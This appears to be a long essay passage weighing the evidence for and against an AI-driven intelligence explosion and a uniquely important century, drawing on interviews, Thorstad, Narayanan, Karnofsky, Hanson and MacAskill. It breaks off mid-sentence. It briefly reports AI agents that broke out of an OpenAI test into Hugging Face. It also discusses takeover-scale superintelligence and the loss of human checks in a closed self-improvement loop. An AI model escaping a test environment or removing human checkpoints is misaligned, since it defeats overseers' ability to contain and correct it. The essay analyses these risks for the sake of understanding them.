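For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

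Twenty-two interviews covered what would signal a rapid acceleration or change the interviewees' minds. Coding ability came up most often, eight times. One professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code, all correct. Five people wanted a demonstration, such as AI training a modest language model almost entirely by itself. A nonprofit researcher suggested looking for AI that made researchers ten times as productive. Two people mentioned companies deciding to keep models internal.

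One company researcher was waiting for AI to complete 40-hour tasks, which he thought might be five doublings away. He assumed that task length would double every four months, which would put the milestone around spring 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would come in the summer of 2028. Task length can be used to forecast when a milestone will arrive, but the date depends heavily on which period of the trend the forecaster extrapolates from.

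Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff have seen more of the progress, but they also have more reason to exaggerate it. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". The same evidence is therefore unlikely to convince both groups at the same time.

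The interviews also cast doubt on how much outsiders would see. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced research systems for themselves. In the detailed results, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, while a fifth expected public release. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. Only one in seven of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The study is therefore better evidence of what informed people would look for than of how many in the field agree.

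### A slope too steep to act on

People could see this evidence and still have too little time to act on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but far too steep. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. This is gradual in Christiano's sense, but many governments would struggle to pass and enforce a major law in that time.

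Suppose a government waits until AI progress has doubled in speed, and then starts work on a safeguard that takes two years. If the speed keeps doubling every six months, AI will advance as much before the safeguard is ready as it would have in about 22 years at the old pace. This is a serious objection to relying on visible acceleration, since the government in this example noticed it quite early.

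The best reply is to prepare in advance. Chan and colleagues want governments to do this and then activate their preparations as evidence appears, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. If the government had already built its safeguard and needed only a month to switch it on, AI would make about two months' worth of progress during that month. Early signals are far more useful to people who already have a plan, although governments may be reluctant to pay for one before the signals arrive.

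Christiano no longer seems willing to rely on superintelligence arriving gradually. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. World output has not doubled in any recent four-year period, so his 2018 prediction would fail if such a system arrived that soon and quickly led to output doubling within a year. His broader expectation, that people would be alarmed well beforehand, has held up better.

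He now wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that he wants alignment to be ready too, and puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano worries that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. The companies might then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

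## The view that no explosion is coming

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much warning people would get of an intelligence explosion, but both thought one was likely. Sceptics doubt that one is coming. If the sceptics are right, anyone who announces that an explosion has begun is mistaken, however carefully they have looked at the evidence.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the usual forecast into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI and greatly speed up its progress, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Sceptics can accept one claim and reject the next, so evidence that refutes one sceptic may not refute another.

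### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that believers in an intelligence explosion have little evidence for the kind of growth they assume. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might come close to the human level. He disputed that self-improving AI would then become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond people.

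Even exponential growth is often too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity on a particular date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

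Thorstad uses world population to show what can go wrong with such curves. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make it infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

His main reason for expecting AI to slow down too is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are easy to fool and get caught first, and the ones that remain are deeper and shrewder. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between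 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up for this with far more staff and money.

Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this. They might be better than people at keeping up with a huge literature, but the difficulty lies in the problem itself, and after a while they too would run out of easy discoveries. Even a small decline in productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

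He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot go any faster, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity are all hard to speed up by a factor of thousands, and chip designers are reaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, he doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the resources put into it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and few people would say they have. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance.

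Thorstad concludes that the burden of proof is on the believers. He calls their claim extraordinary, by which he means that it has a low prior probability, so it is not enough for them to show that explosive growth is possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations. He finds that the best-known defences fall short:

- David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, because a fairly small difference between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation, taken from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. It also confuses intelligence with a talent for designing machines, which many people more intelligent than Turing lacked.
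- Bostrom divided the effort put into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it, and got hyperbolic growth by assuming that the difficulty falls as AI becomes more intelligent. He supported this by supposing that computing capacity had kept doubling on roughly constant effort. The eighteenfold fall in productivity shows that the effort was nothing like constant.

### How much of Thorstad's case survives

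The best reply from people who expect an explosion also draws on the history of chips. Chips kept improving for four decades, although each improvement took more research, because the amount of research grew as well. In an intelligence explosion, AI progress would enlarge the research workforce. Progress would then speed up only if the workforce grew faster than the problems got harder, and figures on drugs and crops cannot show whether that would happen in AI.

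The argument from bottlenecks is also weaker than it seems, because a tenfold speed-up would still be roughly what Chan and colleagues mean by an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an economists' formula for how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. With one pessimistic setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about thirty times as fast, which would still fit a year's worth of progress into about twelve days.

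Thorstad therefore has a strong case against being confident that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent than people, but a much weaker one against years of progress happening in months. He could fairly reply that a burst of progress that soon levels off is like population growth, impressive but not a break in history. He might then agree with Chan and colleagues about what will happen, but not about whether to call it an intelligence explosion.

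Thorstad's evidence that performance improves only linearly depends partly on the scale used to measure it, as Ord showed with chess ratings. Thorstad invited believers in an explosion to name a plausible measure that showed consistent exponential improvement. The length of tasks that AI can complete is a reasonable candidate, because it has doubled regularly. But it is only a partial answer, because the computing power that companies put into AI also grew exponentially over the same period.

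AI's mathematical results in 2026 are harder for him to explain. The Riemann hypothesis was about as hard as any open problem in mathematics. After Claude helped to prove it in November, Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. Nobody can now assume that AI will stall where human researchers did. But a better researcher may solve many problems that were previously out of reach and then slow down again, so one remarkable year does not show that ideas have stopped getting harder to find. A computer can also check a proof without any experiment, whereas AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

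In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the burden of proof has moved to the sceptics. People once reasonably assumed that AI couldn't do something until somebody showed that it could, but theahura has yet to hear why any particular human ability should be beyond AI. This is fairly persuasive about AI's abilities, but Thorstad asked for evidence of sustained growth, which a list of abilities doesn't provide.

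The prior also matters a great deal. If evidence is twenty times as likely when an explosion is coming as when it isn't, someone who started at 1% should move to about 17%, and someone who started at 10% should move to about 69%. A low prior is reasonable for growth of a thousandfold or more, but less so for the smaller acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe.

### AI as a normal technology

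The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on how long AI takes to change anything than on how intelligent it might become. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but which nobody treats as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that they did not mean mundane or predictable.

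People who expect no explosion distinguish the invention of a method from its effects. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* give the example of language models. Researchers first develop the models, companies then build products such as AI code editors, individuals start making simple apps with those products, and eventually people adapt to extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own pace, and a breakthrough in the first doesn't necessarily speed up the last. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them, which took decades. Narayanan expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades too.

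This argument has held up well in software, where one might have expected it to fail first. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that a year earlier many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies and teams have since more or less reached that point. They still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are much better off.

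He was commenting on a chart in which Anthropic showed how much of its own work AI had automated. He warned that no step in this sequence guarantees the next: delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He expects people to hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. If an AI runs fifty experiments overnight, for example, someone still has to notice that the third result is strange, remember a conversation from last month that might explain it, and persuade a colleague to drop what she is doing. If AI cannot take over that kind of work, people will continue to limit the pace of progress.

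Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers become more productive while science as a whole slows by most measures. He thinks AI makes this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models end up with similar ideas. An AI company could therefore produce far more research without making much more progress.

People who expect an intelligence explosion have a good answer to the argument from slow adoption. AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals, courts and factories to reorganise. Narayanan now seems to accept much of this. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. That is a very large exception, because whether such a discontinuity will happen is the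 question in dispute. But he also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

The argument about leftover work applies inside AI companies, where the evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had stayed steady even though AI wrote most of its code. theahura thinks companies could automate the leftover work by paying people to record themselves doing it and training AI on the recordings. That might work for jobs with visible steps, but a recording may not capture why a researcher distrusted a result.

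In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) considers a similar objection from Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can pursue without gaming them. Patel replied that AI research already has such measures. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that advances in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, for example, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

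Wu had also said that good data takes a lot of human work. In reply, Patel described work with a Princeton student that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially, which required expertise only in machine learning. If so, AI that was good at machine learning could improve data too.

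Patel's argument is strongest for the parts of research where results can be scored. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he explains that progress in areas with checkable answers, above all mathematics, helped persuade him to abandon his earlier view that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Yet he concedes that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and complains that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". Researchers also have to choose which scores matter, and that task may be more like video editing than mathematics.

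### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought the idea of a mind that makes itself smarter was mistaken. In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence only works as part of a larger system, which includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, could do little. Most of what people can do today depends on language, books, tools and institutions that earlier generations built, and someone with an equally good brain ten thousand years ago could do very little of it. On this view, a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings, which civilisation improves slowly.

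Chollet added that science is already a system that improves itself. Scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments that lead to further discoveries, but exponentially growing resources have produced only roughly steady progress. Field and colleagues count him among the critics who think such limits would prevent AI from rapidly outgrowing human understanding and control.

Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees is a partial reply to this. A chimpanzee raised in a human home, surrounded by human culture, still doesn't learn physics, so the brain matters a great deal too. AI also gets the benefits of civilisation easily. It learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and a company can give millions of copies the same tools and let them share what they find. The copies' surroundings would then improve along with them, perhaps much faster than human culture does.

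Chollet's argument should be weakest in mathematics, because a mathematician needs so little from the outside world, so the proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence against him than they might seem. They show that AI can go well beyond the culture it learned from, at least in a subject where it can check its own work. We can't infer from them how quickly it could improve at medicine or robotics, where it has to wait for patients to recover or machines to break. AI research is somewhere in between, since most of it is done on computers but many experiments are slow and expensive.

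In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to its prior knowledge. Patel's test with an unfamiliar video game is similar, and Patel agrees that people still learn new games much faster than AI does. If AI closed that gap quickly, it would count against Chollet's view, probably more than an AI proof of another famous theorem would.

### Erdil's one chance in five

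Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is a milder sceptic. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked him and Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, how soon they expected extreme superintelligence. Erdil said their main disagreement was about a software-driven explosion strong enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. This would require the feedback to continue through many orders of magnitude before dying out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence and gives such an explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

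Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that problems such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doubts they would disappear that quickly. An AI that learns slowly might be slow to discover how to learn faster, and we can't infer from its ability to do a researcher's job how much better the next AI would be.

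Erdil has changed his dates. In April 2025 he told Patel that he expected AI to become able to do all remote work in about 2045. Full automation presumably includes physical work too and so should come later, yet his date for it is five years earlier. Even before the results of 2026, he admitted in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics.

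One of Erdil's earlier reasons, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, was that acting effectively in the world is much harder than specialised reasoning. An AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot edit a video fits this view rather well. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test and into Hugging Face fit it less well, because they could pursue a goal through several obstacles. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If it does neither, his doubts about general ability will look stronger.

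His position shows how far scepticism had shifted by late 2026. He put the chance at one in five within about three years, whereas Thorstad had treated the idea of an explosion as an extraordinary claim. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that civilisation needs a plan in either case.

### Recognising something that may not happen

If there is no explosion, every claim to see one coming is a false alarm, even a well-informed one. Von Foerster was wrong even though his formula fitted good population figures, which illustrates Ord's warning that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion is coming. That warning applies to steady progress in 2026 as much as to acceleration.

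False alarms have drawbacks. Thorstad suggests that if the danger is distant, much of today's safety research may be irrelevant by the time it arrives, just as precautions designed for the rule-based AI of past decades would do little for current systems. Later generations might also be richer and better informed. Someone who shares Erdil's estimate might still want to hear every such alarm, even though they would expect four out of five to be false.

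Sceptics also can never confirm the general claim that no explosion is coming, because believers can always move the predicted date later. They can confirm only a forecast with a deadline, such as that no explosion will happen by 2030.

A large change might still happen without an explosion, and on Narayanan's view people would struggle to say when. He notes that researchers can see their own productivity rise, but real progress only becomes clear in retrospect. A factory owner who bought an electric motor in 1900 would have known the date of the purchase but not whether the electrical age had begun, and that question would not have made much sense. Historians may someday date the change brought by AI to a particular year, perhaps one that seemed unremarkable to most people who lived through it.

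Narayanan does think that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without human involvement, would deserve immediate attention. He regards the human bottleneck as a good thing because it gives people enough points at which to check what AI is doing, and he worries that a closed loop could remove those checks. He would rather regulators watched for such a loop than for superintelligence or a particular amount of computing power. The loop would also be easier to recognise, provided the company running it allowed outsiders to inspect it.

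## The view that this era stands out from all others

The present could be a unique period in history even if Narayanan is right that AI will change the world slowly. Parfit did not mention AI when he argued that the present is unique.

### Parfit, Sagan and Ord

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He explained why in *On What Matters* (2011), where he used the phrase "hinge of history". He argued that the world had never changed as fast as in the previous two centuries, and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, which collects these passages, also quotes his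 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, where he said that the observable universe probably contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only humanity could start a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and he warned that "we could blow it".

Parfit's reasoning seems to be that people have become able to destroy everything before they have spread far enough to be safe. The period he had in mind lasts centuries, so it could include his grandparents and people born in 2300. He did not say which generation within it would matter most.

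The astronomer Carl Sagan told a similar story in *Pale Blue Dot*, but about planets in general. Intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and very quickly build things that can save or end lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do with this power and survive the "time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought the danger came from growing powerful without becoming equally wise.

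Ord agreed. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys its potential. He put the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in ten thousand per century. For most of history people faced only natural risks of this kind, so on his figures this century is well over a thousand times as dangerous as a typical one. The one in six figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but even if the true figure were one in 600, this century would still be about seventeen times as dangerous as a typical one.

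A dangerous time is not always an influential one, though. If an asteroid were going to hit Earth next year and nobody could deflect it, nobody's decisions would make much difference. Sagan and Ord also have to assume that people can reduce the danger, which is plausible because most of the danger they describe comes from what people do.

### Karnofsky's argument that no view of the future is ordinary

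Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has argued at length that this may be the most important century of all. He doubted it himself for years, because delusions of grandeur seemed a much likelier explanation for such a belief than its being true. MacAskill has developed a formal objection along these lines, based on how improbable it is that any particular generation is the decisive one. The answer from Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), is that every alternative is strange too:

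- Karnofsky thinks AI could cause an explosion in productivity this century, after which people or their digital descendants could soon begin to settle the galaxy. Whoever ran the process might be able to lock in the settlements' values for billions of years.
- Someone more conservative might expect this to take 500 years, or even 100,000, with many civilisations rising and falling in between. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, the difference between this view and Karnofsky's is less than a pixel wide.
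- A sceptic might think that humanity will never settle the galaxy. Karnofsky gives this more than a 50% chance, but he thinks that being sure of it would take extraordinary confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of future people or the certainty of extinction.

He also describes more ordinary situations people might have found themselves in, such as a galaxy full of inhabited planets or a world where space travel and computers seemed impossible. Instead, settling the galaxy seems feasible, and nobody appears to have done it. He would become much less confident if astronomers found intelligent life elsewhere, because whatever had stopped those creatures from spreading would probably stop humans too.

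The argument works well against the conservative. If a galactic civilisation lasted ten billion years, the 100,000 years before it began would equal a thousandth of one per cent of its history, and anyone alive during them would be remarkably early. But those 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries, and the chart gives no reason to single out ours. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view is less urgent for the present generation. A hunter 50,000 years ago would also look very early on such a chart, but could hardly have influenced the settlement of the galaxy on purpose.

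The argument works less well against the sceptic. Someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth for another million years and then die out may be overconfident, but she does not have to believe that 2026 is special. Karnofsky calls her view "wild" because of how sure she would have to be, not because it makes the present a remarkable time.

### Why growth cannot continue at this rate

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky made a separate argument from economic growth. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone can remember, so this seems normal. He worked out what would happen if it kept growing at 2%:

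1. Output would double about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200 times as large as it is now, or about 3 × 10^70 times.
2. The Milky Way contains at most about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Karnofsky got this figure by dividing a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, which is the lightest kind.
3. People could not use atoms from outside the galaxy, because reaching them within 8,200 years would mean travelling faster than light.
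4. Each atom would therefore have to support more than five economies the size of today's.

If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would reach the limit sooner, equalling the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky reports some readers' objection that creativity could keep making life better without using more material. He had already allowed that people might learn to support several of today's civilisations on each atom, but said this would transform life far more than anything in history has. So the objection does not support the idea that the next 8,000 years could be like the last fifty. The calculation shows that growth at today's rate must eventually slow or end, unless economic value becomes almost entirely unconnected to physical things.

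Karnofsky infers only that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, since there is room for about 82 centuries of growth at the current rate. This does not prove that the decisive moment is this century, or that there will be one. If growth fell steadily from 2% a year to zero over the next thousand years, the economy would end up about 22,000 times as large as it is now, the galaxy would have plenty of atoms left, and no single century need have been decisive.

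One common response to Karnofsky was to ask him to call back in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he replied that he tries to imagine himself as an observer billions of years old, for whom today's growth has only just started. This is a good way to see how unusual modern growth is, but an observer that old would barely notice the difference between this century and the next.

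The limits show that an explosion in growth would have to be short. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20. If growth ever explodes, the people alive at the time will be living in an exceptional period. Karnofsky thinks this could happen soon because of AI. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021), he was unsure about the suggestion that even a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century might be enough for many of his conclusions. He relied on there being a "really good chance", because AI might cause a massive acceleration in growth and science.

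### Earlier changes in the pace of growth

The economy has sped up before, though apparently not often. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as a few long periods, or "modes", of steady exponential growth. His preferred version has three:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
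|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

On this model, growth has sped up only twice, each time by a factor of more than a hundred. Hanson calculated that if the next change matched the shift from hunting to farming, which made growth about 246 times as fast, output would double every 1.3 weeks. His other comparisons gave 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

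Hanson could say much less about when the next growth mode might arrive. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before he wrote the paper. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120. In another version of the paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

The model has not done very well on recent growth either. Hanson thought the economy was still in a slow transition to the industrial mode, with the halfway point in 2020. By his formula, output should have been doubling about every twelve or thirteen years by then, but the most recent doubling before 2020 took 19 years. When he fitted the model only to data from before 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold, and the model's estimate was too low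 mainly because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

Other researchers see one long acceleration instead of separate jumps. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a curve in which the economy tends to grow faster as it gets larger, with random shocks along the way. His best estimate is that the curve reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman knew this was impossible and took it as a sign that such a system is unstable and could explode or collapse. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the curve predicts from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower.

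The population curve that Thorstad used as a warning was of the same kind. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, which has now passed. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and the real margin of error was five and a half years either way. Population will not be infinite in 2032 either. But the formula gave fairly accurate projections for three decades, so anyone who checked it every year would have been encouraged. Its accuracy began to falter in about 1993 because people were choosing to have fewer children.

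The ancient data are much worse than the modern. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BC comes from multiplying an estimated four million people by $400 each, a rough value for bare subsistence. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced one influential set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's figures for early farming come from the same population tables. Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating all along, and thought a single change around the Industrial Revolution fitted the data at least as well.

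A commenter replied that discarding the bad data removes evidence against continuous acceleration as well as evidence for it. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. A model with several separate modes also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. This is a reasonable defence of continuous acceleration as a hypothesis, but it leaves only about five centuries of good evidence for a trend supposed to cover more than ten thousand years.

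The dispute has little effect on whether the modern era stands out. As *A note on historical economic growth* points out, growth since the Industrial Revolution has been dramatically faster than the growth before it and has lasted for a far shorter time, whichever model is right. The dispute matters more for whether growth will speed up again. Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, argues that someone who trusts none of these models should still give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up so much in the past. It also describes how AI could cause explosive growth if machines could do nearly all the work that people do, since more machines would then produce more output, which would pay for still more machines. But growth has been roughly constant since 1900, and two or three earlier changes are too few to predict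 in which century the next will come.

### Whether the danger would end

A time of perils is temporary by definition, but Thorstad doubts that this one will end soon. In *High risk, low reward*, he first supposes that it never ends. If humanity has a 20% chance of extinction every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Halving the risk for this century alone is then worth only half a century of human life, because the people it saves will soon face the same danger again. Halving the risk would be worth the same if it were 2% per century.

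The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is r per century for N dangerous centuries and then falls to s, and each century of human life has the value v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·v·(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is what people gain while the danger lasts, and it is always less than one century's worth. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future. The table shows what it is worth, in centuries of human life, to cut this century's risk by a tenth if that risk is 20%:

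| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

So the danger must end quickly, and the world must be extremely safe afterwards. Parfit's "few centuries" might be short enough, but Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a large fall in risk. If powerful technology created the danger, more powerful technology could well make it worse.

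Thorstad considers whether greater wisdom, greater wealth or the settlement of space could make humanity much safer. Sagan and Ord hoped for wisdom, but Thorstad complains that they give few details of how it would grow or how it would reduce the risk so much. If all nations united, for example, their common government would have more reason to reduce the risk because it would have more people to protect. But it would have at most twenty times as much reason as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as much as India or China, which each have more than 15%.

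Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they may do with pollution. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the greatest risks come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

Settling other planets, which Parfit and Sagan both had in mind, would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. By Ord's estimates, though, these natural risks are a tiny part of the total risk, and a colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but building them would take many millennia.

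In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the risks, because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper. That possibility is the best reply to him. An AI powerful enough to be the main threat to humanity would also, if it did what people wanted, be powerful enough to find a hidden bioweapons laboratory or stop a hostile rival, and it might do so within years. If AI reduced the risk to one in a million per century by 2100, then by Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 20,000 centuries.

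A risk that low would mean surviving for about a hundred million years on average. Whatever kept the world safe would have to work for all that time, and hardly anyone would want it to if it also preserved a tyranny. The reply also depends on AI becoming immensely capable soon, so someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming has less reason to think the danger will end. Someone who accepts the reply also cannot use this century's special importance as separate evidence that an explosion is near, because their case for that importance already relies on powerful AI. Parfit's claim about the next few centuries avoids this problem, and it could be true even if such AI did not arrive until 2250.

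## The view that our generation is very unlikely to be the decisive one

Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, but the philosopher William MacAskill asked whether the people alive today are the decisive ones. He concluded in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that they very probably are not. He had posted an earlier version online as *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), and Ord and others disputed it at length in the comments.

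### What MacAskill means by influence

MacAskill defined the influence of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time rather than investing it. He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or pass it on to later generations. He also assumed longtermism, the view that an action's effects on the very distant future matter most.

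Influence in this sense depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if she never tried. Influence also requires knowledge. If a hunter-gatherer could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call the moment pivotal but not influential. Population matters too. More may have happened in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, but the seventeenth had about a fifth as many people, so each person alive then might have been able to do more.

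He tested the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live (among the top million, say), out of an astronomical number. This is bolder than Parfit's claim because it singles out people alive now and assumes that humanity has an enormous future.

### The argument from the prior

His first argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom named. Under this assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from everyone who ever lives, before considering any evidence about their own position. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so if we know nothing about how funny a particular Scot is, the chance that he is one of the country's hundred funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million.

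Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. With only a billion people per century, that would mean ten thousand trillion people to come. If humanity also settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each, there would be a trillion trillion. The chance that any given person among them is one of the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill did not insist on these figures, but even with a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would be only one in a hundred million.

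A low prior can be overcome by strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after seeing the evidence are

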